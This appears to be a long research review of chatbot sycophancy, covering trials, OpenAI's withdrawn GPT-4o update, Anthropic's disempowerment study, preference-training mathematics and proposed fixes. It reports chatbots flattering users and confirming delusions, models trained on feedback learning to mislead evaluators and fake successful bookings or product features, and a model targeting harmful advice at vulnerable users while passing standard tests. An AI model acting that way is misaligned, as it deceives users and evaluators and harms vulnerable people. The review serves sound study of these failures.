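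The data only weakly support the idea that chatbots help with facts and harm with feelings and morals. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, choices converged less on moral tasks (0.07) than on others (0.16), but the difference was not significant. Two other trials don't fit the pattern. People did badly with the default chatbot on Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, which had a correct answer, and the breakup chatbot dealt only with feelings. A better guess is that the outcome depends on whether the chatbot tells people something they don't already know or believe, such as a fact about taxes or a doubt that a breakup was really their own fault.

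Whether stakes or duration affect the gap remains guesswork. None of these trials randomly varied how much a decision mattered, and both good and bad results occurred in single sessions and over several weeks. Purpose-built chatbots such as *overit* and Flourish may have done well because of their design, but this is unproven because neither trial included an ordinary chatbot for comparison.

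## Evidence from chatbots in public use

Researchers usually keep the stakes low in trials. Cheng and colleagues chose mild conflicts, and Conlon and Schwardmann put a few dollars at stake in most decisions. People using chatbots on their own may ask whether to leave a marriage, or whether the police are following them. Companies hold records of millions of such conversations, so they can look for problems too rare to show up in a trial of a thousand people. Companies also have ratings from people who were using the chatbot for their own purposes.

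Records of public chatbot use rarely show what caused what, since distress can lead to heavy use as well as result from it. They also usually end with the conversation. If someone sends a message the chatbot wrote for her and loses a friend over it, the company finds out only if she comes back and says so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI released and withdrew within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second, dated May 2, it explained how the update had passed the company's checks.

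The update combined several changes, including changes to the chatbot's memory and to how training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts. The results generally looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test comparing a small share of users who tried the new version with users of the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), cites four employees who said these users were also more likely to come back daily.

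Accounts of the testers' unease differ. OpenAI writes that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch, as the article implies, some people at the company knew what was wrong, but the company still gave more weight to the user metrics.

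OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one user jokingly pitched a café serving soggy cereal and was told the plan had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version from late March, which took about 24 hours. That version also had the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

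OpenAI's A/B test of the update was probably a randomized comparison like the trials, since companies normally assign users to such tests at random. The update raised satisfaction, but OpenAI describes no measure of how users fared, so the test results don't establish whether satisfaction and welfare diverged. The company says the update validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, but this describes the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users.

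The A/B result also seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that users slightly disliked extra flattery on top of the default. But OpenAI had also tried to make the new version better at science and coding, so users may have liked it for reasons other than flattery. The complaints after the release don't resolve the conflict, because they came from the most vocal users, and the average user may have felt differently.

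### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In its first account, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities and said it would heavily weight "long-term user satisfaction". That may be better than judging single replies, but it still measures satisfaction rather than welfare. In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

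Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by late 2025, ChatGPT users could choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". They also report that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and challenged delusional thinking. An OpenAI document from October 2025 adds test sets, including one for emotional reliance, to the company's baseline safety evaluations. These tests grade the chatbot's replies, so they can show whether its behavior improved but not whether users are better off.

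OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it "changed how we use feedback" and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it does not explain either. It also says it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. User preferences still help determine which model answers a question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the component that makes this choice learns partly from how often users prefer its responses, alongside measured correctness.

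GPT-5 also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to reverse course. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. As the trials suggested, making a chatbot less agreeable can reduce user satisfaction. A year later, the Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér* (PCWPlus) described OpenAI as placing more emphasis on having ChatGPT disagree when warranted.

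The promise to block launches is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a company does not have to announce that it has held a model back, or why.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

OpenAI's A/B test had ratings but no measure of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The paper calls a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions go against her values. Having accurate beliefs is a familiar welfare outcome, and the other two criteria are close to the view that a person does well by getting what she would want on reflection.

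A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, or whether a conversation could have this effect. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the potential was at least moderate, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

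The table combines these results with a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down. "Baseline" is the share of ratings in that sample that were thumbs up.

| | Beliefs | Value judgments | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a severe case | Chatbot confirms a delusion or makes something up | User relies on the chatbot for moral verdicts | User hands over many decisions |
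| Severe potential | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs that it happened | 1 in about 2,100 | None found | 1 in about 5,600 |
| Thumbs up, moderate or severe potential | Above baseline | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Thumbs up, signs that it happened | Above baseline | Below baseline | Below baseline |

Severe cases make up a small share of conversations, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Milder cases are more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind, according to Anthropic. These rates count conversations, not people. If the severe belief cases were spread evenly across users, someone who had five conversations a day would have one or two a year. They are probably concentrated among fewer people, because the potential was higher when users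 seemed vulnerable or dependent on the chatbot.

The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation. In some conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse a user's claims of being stalked by a coordinated network, and the claims became more elaborate. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, which cover things like moral verdicts and romantic messages that people rarely ask for when working on software.

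Sycophancy is more common than these severe outcomes. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes a later Anthropic study in which a classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

The rates of severe potential are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. They report that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. On a four-level scale, however, a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". Small errors also matter when cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe for beliefs, these errors would make up about two-thirds of the reported cases.

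### Ratings and regret

The pattern in these ratings resembles the divergence found in some trials, since users seemed to prefer the conversations most likely to harm them. But only a minority of users give a thumbs up or thumbs down, and they choose when to do so. Anthropic says the rated conversations probably include too many notably good or bad ones.

Thumbs ratings can make one kind of conversation look far more popular than another even when people are equally content with both. In an invented example, people have 10,000 practical conversations and 10,000 personal ones, and are content with 90% of each. Discontented users click thumbs down 5% of the time, which gives each group 50 thumbs down. Contented users click thumbs up after 1% of practical conversations but 3% of personal ones, perhaps because they feel grateful. Practical conversations then get 90 thumbs up, or 64% of their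 ratings, and personal ones get 270, or 84%.

Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so the mix of topics does not explain it, but the mix of users still could. Ratings of potential depend partly on what the user does, such as asking for verdicts and accepting them, and someone who trusts Claude that much will probably also rate it highly. There is no way to know how the same person would have rated a franker reply. The researchers conclude only that if users had noticed and disliked these features, their ratings should have shown it.

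Anthropic also writes that the pattern "reversed" when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. It did reverse for actions and value judgments, but partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, and people who write "you made me do stupid things" are unlikely to click thumbs up. They identified distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The ratings therefore cannot show that people generally come to regret acting on a chatbot's advice.

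Some users sent a romantic interest or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Signs that users had acted on Claude's output and regretted it appeared in about 270 conversations, roughly 2% of those with at least moderate potential to distort actions. Among conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, about 10% showed signs of actual distortion, and most of those users kept the false belief. Both shares could be too low, because people may regret something without telling the chatbot, and those who still hold a false belief have nothing to regret yet. Complaints would therefore underrepresent the users who were misled most thoroughly.

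### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI published a study of usage records as a companion to its trial with MIT, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud with the chatbot, and compared a random sample of its users with heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active on at least one day.

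Emotional conversations were concentrated among a few people. Of about 6,000 heavy users, most triggered a typical classifier of emotional content in less than 1% of their conversations, but a small number did so in more than half. Most users' conversations did not become more emotional over time, but a few people's did. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in those people's lives caused the change.

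A user survey received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, and most people in both groups did not. Among the roughly 400 heavy users who could be matched to enough English conversations, those who called it a friend had more emotional conversations. The survey probably missed many of the people the study was about, because it appeared as an optional pop-up on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

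Usage records can be misleading about causes. In an earlier sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that a humanlike voice draws people into emotional conversations. They conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice.

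### What forum users say about flattery

Neither company's records show whether users knew that the chatbot was flattering them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) looked for users who did know. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025.

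Some users noticed stock praise at the start of every answer. Others tested the chatbot, for instance by proposing a bad business plan to see whether it would object, or by asking the same question with a different slant. Many compared its answers with those of other chatbots. To get franker replies, some users wrote standing instructions, asked questions that did not hint at the answer they wanted, or switched to a competitor, while others just skipped over the compliments.

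Most students in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues had not noticed sycophancy. The forum study is based on a search for posts about flattery, so it doesn't measure how many users notice sycophancy. It does show that attentive users can find ways to test for sycophancy when they have time and already know something about the subject.

Noshin and colleagues classed 9.96% of the discussions as positive about sycophancy or related behavior and 9.46% as negative. They counted words from lists, a method that can easily misclassify sarcasm as praise, so the near tie means little. The individual accounts are more useful. One user had been sure that a project would succeed, then lost all motivation on realizing that the chatbot praised everything. Another, who had an anxiety disorder, complained that the chatbot supplied illness statistics on request and made the anxiety worse.

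Other users said validation had helped them, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. A self-described mental health practitioner argued that GPT-4o did more than compliment people, because it recognized how hard it had been for them to seek help. Several users compared this to the warmth and acceptance that some therapists offer on principle. When one commenter criticized a divorcing woman's reliance on a chatbot that never challenged her, another replied that validation might have been exactly what she needed.

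The forum users may be right about their own cases. Encouragement may be warranted for someone who blames herself too much, and then it isn't sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people felt better right after talking to a sycophantic chatbot. But the forum users can't compare how they are with how they would have been after a warm but franker conversation. Some of the praise may also come from people who missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with the cooler GPT-5 during the months the study covers.

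### Rare harms and average effects

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, found that a month with a friendly chatbot had no effect on average emotional health. Both findings can be true if the harm is rare. Suppose a chatbot causes a severe decline of two standard deviations in 1 in 1,000 users and affects nobody else. The average would fall by 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for even the French trial of 12,365 people to detect. A trial of 2,000 would include about two of the people affected.

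The reported crises do not show how often chatbots cause crises. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and some would have had a crisis that year without it. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Determining whether the chatbot added any cases would require knowing how common such signs are among similar people who don't use chatbots.

Phang and colleagues urge researchers to study the heaviest users instead of averaging over everyone. A trial could recruit these users and randomly offer some of them a less flattering chatbot, which would be easier to justify than giving vulnerable people a more flattering one.

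## How training on user preferences passes the gap on to models

People's ratings of one chatbot help to train the next, so if raters mildly prefer replies that agree with them, a model can develop a strong habit of agreeing. OpenAI partly blamed the sycophancy of its withdrawn GPT-4o update on training with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The mathematics of preference-based training shows how such a habit can form, and that the same training would make a model less sycophantic if raters preferred frank replies.

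### From comparisons to a chatbot

A reward model gives every reply a score, its reward *r*. To fit these scores to people's comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

When two replies have equal rewards, raters prefer each one half the time. Developers know how often raters prefer each reply, so they apply the formula in reverse to find the rewards. If raters prefer reply A to reply B with probability *p*, A's reward is higher than B's by ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

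Next, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn higher rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from its earlier behavior. A number called β sets the size of the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the ideal result of this step. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference-based training.) Each reply's new probability is

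old probability × exp(*r* / β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

A smaller β means a weaker penalty, so training favors high-reward replies more strongly. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this number, so in their notation a larger β has this effect.

Suppose raters prefer an affirming reply to a frank one 60% of the time, so the reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.405. Suppose also that the chatbot gave both replies equally often before training. With a β of 0.5, training makes the affirming reply exp(0.405 / 0.5), or 2.25, times as likely as the frank one, so the chatbot gives it 69% of the time. With a β of 0.1, the affirming reply becomes about 58 times as likely, and the chatbot gives it 98% of the time. The table shows how the result depends on the raters and on the chatbot's earlier behavior.

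| Raters who prefer the affirming reply | Affirming replies before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 60% | 90% | 93% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 52% | 50% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 31% | 2% |

In the first row, strong training gives nearly everyone the affirming reply, although 40% of raters preferred the frank one. In the last row, a modest preference for frankness almost eliminates affirming replies.

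The example assumes that only two replies are possible, that the reward model matches the raters exactly, that training reaches the ideal result, and that only the raters' preference affects the reward. In practice, companies combine several signals and usually stop training well before the ideal result. The values of β are illustrative, because the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards.

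The 60% is realistic, however. In the live-chat trial by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming chatbot's advantage in quality ratings had a Cohen's d of about 0.3. This means that if we picked one random user of each chatbot, the user of the affirming one would have given a higher rating than the user of the disapproving one about 58% of the time. An effect that looks small in a trial can therefore have a large influence on a model.

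When there are more than two possible replies, training does not always favor the kind with the higher average reward. Suppose all frank replies have a reward of 0.5, while 90% of affirming replies have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 2. Affirming replies have the lower average, 0.2, so weak training makes them rarer. But stronger training, at a β of 0.5, makes the few high-reward ones so much more likely that affirming replies become more common overall. Shapira and colleagues point out that, for this reason, a company could see sycophancy fall early in training and rise later.

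### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters preferred replies that agreed with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from data that Anthropic had collected for training. GPT-4 labeled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful replies, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

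The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Detail probably accounted for part of the difference, because corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic reply outscored these explained corrections 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

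Newer work suggests that raters do prefer agreement, but how strongly depends on who is rating and what they are rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how validating replies were in three datasets. They also had it judge whether the user's claim was right, to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. The two replies were equally validating in 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Their figures imply that in the remaining comparisons, raters chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models. The share was only about 52% in Community Alignment, which used raters from five countries.

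Much of this agreement was deserved, since raters often favored validation when the user was right. The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, validating replies won more often than they lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, and in Anthropic's data, by 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, they lost more often than they won, by 2.3 points. The three datasets had different raters, instructions and messages, so it is unclear which difference mattered most. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding even deserved agreement could teach a model to agree with false claims too.

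*ELEPHANT* (2025) reports on 1,404 requests for personal advice from three other preference datasets. The preferred replies were more emotionally validating and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters may therefore like comfort without minding if a reply questions their assumptions.

Shapira and colleagues used several public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. Sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

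### Approval without accuracy

Even raters who want correct answers can reward wrong ones if they cannot tell the difference. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They paid people to judge whether the results were correct, with bonuses for accurate judgments, and gave them three minutes per answer and ten per program.

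Training a model with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised the share of its answers that people approved by 9.4 percentage points, but barely improved the answers' accuracy. People accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7%, and 47.9% of its wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

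Approval in this experiment meant believing that an answer was correct, so it does not quite measure satisfaction. The programming reward also came from two easy automatic tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. When they instead rewarded answers that were actually correct, the same kind of training made the models more accurate and they misled people far less, so the problem was the flawed reward.

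A model can also learn to give harmful replies only to the users who reward them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Meta model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setup, 98% of users gave sensible feedback. The other 2%, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, liked replies that encouraged harmful wishes, such as using drugs. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change, because those tests did not include the cues that set off the harmful replies.

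Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But one booking assistant, which had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, then learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The researchers designed some simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback affects a model but not how often real people give it. The high ratings of potentially disempowering Claude conversations suggest that some real users may also reward harm.

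*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often real users will react to a reply with "Love". Across ten earlier versions of a chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rates. Love reactions were also associated with users staying longer, which is another measure of satisfaction. The developers found that the reward mainly captured a positive tone, and recommended using it only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

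### Sycophancy from earlier training

If preference-based training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before that training than after it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. A *base model* has only learned to predict text. It then learns to imitate example conversations, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*, and preference-based training follows.

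The researchers used three tests: whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's opinions, and whether it validates users who ask for personal advice. Preference-based training raised sycophancy in four of the nine resulting comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. After imitation alone, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference-based training.

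Some of the increases may have been small because the models already agreed with users' opinions 80% to 92% of the time before preference-based training, which left little room for more. In the worked example, a chatbot that starts at 90% gains only 5 percentage points at a β of 0.5. Limited room can't explain the results for abandoned answers, where scores started between 51% and 61% and fell in two of the three families.

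Preferences may also have influenced the earlier stage. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, larger commercial models wrote many of the example conversations, and those models had themselves been trained on preferences. The small models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. In the small models' own preference data, the preferred replies were also slightly more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as measured from the models' internal activations.

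*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model versions from five families. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. This conflicts with Yang and colleagues' test, in which base models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. Differences in method may explain the conflict, since that test used up to four increasingly forceful objections and base models often write malformed replies. Both studies are compatible with models learning to give way during imitation training, before anyone has compared their replies.

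Training a model to imitate example replies can make it sycophantic even if nobody intends it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's side of 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested them on medical questions, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

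| Type of question | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Plain question, average of all tasks | 7.4 |
| User mentions feeling sad | 11.9 |
| User states a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| User states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers also trained two models in the same way on cold replies. These did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone was not the cause. The warm models did about as well as before on most general tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had smaller and less consistent effects. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 has a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

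No rater rewarded agreement in this experiment, so a company that makes its chatbot warmer to please users could increase sycophancy even without training on their ratings. It is less clear that warmth must increase sycophancy. The models learned from replies with a warmer tone but otherwise ordinary content. Examples in which the chatbot kindly but firmly corrects someone might teach models to stay warm when they disagree.

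### Ratings given too early

Developers mostly collect ratings right after a reply, when people have little experience with the chatbot and haven't seen how its advice turns out. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly chatbots lost much of their early appeal within a month. Suppose that in the worked example, the preference for affirming replies falls from 60% to 52% once people know the chatbot well. At a β of 0.1, a model trained on the early ratings gives affirming replies 98% of the time, while one trained on the later ratings gives them 69% of the time.

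The second problem is that raters who have to predict how advice will turn out may rely on what the chatbot told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *foresight* and proposes replacing it with *hindsight*. A language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what happens next, and the rater judges the conversation only after seeing the simulated outcome.

The researchers tried this with a shopping assistant that knew the features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. In training, another language model played both the customer and the rater. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training, but the simulated customers made worse purchases. The assistant had learned to claim falsely, for example, that a television had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and the quality of the purchases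 rose together.

Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with an assistant trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements. Utility was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

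| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (based on returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two assistants were nearly identical, so people did not prefer the one that harmed them. But a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better assistant. The later ratings clearly differed between the two, and training on hindsight barely lowered initial satisfaction.

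This method suits shopping unusually well because a table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. For advice about a quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how a particular friend would respond to an apology. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can be somewhat inaccurate, since its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the user and so don't reward misleading answers. Even without that incentive to deceive, the errors can produce bad advice. If the simulator wrongly predicted that friends rarely forgive, training would reward a chatbot for discouraging apologies.

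Hindsight also leaves out outcomes that people never see. In the shopping experiment, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not regret missing a good product. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologize to a friend may never learn that the friend would have forgiven her. The benefits of training on hindsight ratings may also not extend far beyond the training task. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on hindsight ratings 0.667 and the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700.

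### Ways to reduce sycophancy

Better raters should help, since non-experts had more trouble recognizing the truth about harder misconceptions, but careful raters are not enough. When Wen and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on the judgments of people who had worked without a time limit, the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. A reward model only approximates its raters' judgments, and a chatbot can learn to exploit the errors in that approximation. Experts would also struggle to judge how much agreement a user deserves after hearing only one side of a quarrel.

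Shapira and colleagues suggest that people should not rate the replies to their own messages. Someone with a mistaken belief may prefer replies that affirm it, while an independent rater is less likely to hold it. They present this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

Companies can also replace human raters with a language model that follows written principles, but these principles can also introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write grading rules for 20 desirable qualities. The rules for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. A small model trained with such rules wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 37.9% under neutral rules and 36.9% under rules that favored the opposite qualities. These differences are small,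 even though the researchers had picked qualities likely to cause sycophancy. Randomly chosen qualities increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

A simple change to the reward model's input can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers into each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored the replies. The replies it ranked highest were less sycophantic than those it picked without the request.

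A more direct remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy. In the worked example, it equals the reward gap of 0.405, and the chatbot gives each reply half the time, as it did before training. They proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not train a model with it. Applying it requires reliably detecting when the chatbot agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, which is feasible for trivia but much harder for personal conflicts. The penalty also only prevents an increase, so a model that had already learned sycophancy by imitation would keep it.

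Researchers have also had some success penalizing sycophancy inside the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes discouraging a model from relying on a pattern of activations linked to sycophancy during preference-based training. Sycophancy did not increase, and the model kept the other benefits of the training. Neither removing suspicious examples from the data nor penalizing individual answers helped. Few examples looked sycophantic on their own, so the model may have learned the habit from many slight preferences combined, much as training can lead a model to give a kind of answer 98% of the time when people prefer it only 60% of the time.

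Commercial models vary so much that developers must have considerable control over some kinds of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from five companies with messages containing claims that called for correction or doubt. The rate of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. The lowest rates show that a product can almost entirely avoid this failure, at least when replying to a single message from an unknown user. When the researchers added a short user profile, every model agreed more often, by 7 percentage points on average and 21.4 points at most. Correcting false claims is only part of the problem, since all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann checked gave more arguments for the user's side than against it.

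## Which outcomes laboratories should track

Developers can make a chatbot less sycophantic, but they also need to find out whether its users end up better off. Most measures that large AI companies publish concern either what users think of the chatbot or how it replies.

### What the companies measure now

When OpenAI tests a new version of ChatGPT on a small share of users, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it does not judge success by clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It still tracks how often people return, and in a post about its business it reported record numbers of daily and weekly users. Return use is an ambiguous measure of satisfaction, because people may return to a chatbot that solved their problem or to one they can no longer do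 without.

Google and Meta have both advertised their models' scores on Chatbot Arena, which are based on public votes. Google gave Gemini 3's score when it released the model in November 2025. Meta gave a score for an experimental version of Llama 4 in April 2025, and the site's operators later said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to voters.

Other measures grade the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of *emotional reliance*, in which a language model checks whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%, so failures fell by about 95%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives smaller estimates. Replies that broke the reliance rules fell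 by about 80% in ordinary use, and clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

These figures are not directly comparable because their baselines differ. The automated test probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among its tests for users under 18, and again scores the replies.

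Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test in which another Claude model plays a person in conversations about suicide or self-harm. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of these conversations without standing instructions, and 94% with the instructions used on Anthropic's own website. A company therefore has to test the product people use as well as the model behind it. In a broader audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, one Claude model probed the new model and another scored its behavior on several dozen qualities. Anthropic lists unrealistic scenarios and limited coverage of very long interactions among the audit's blind spots.

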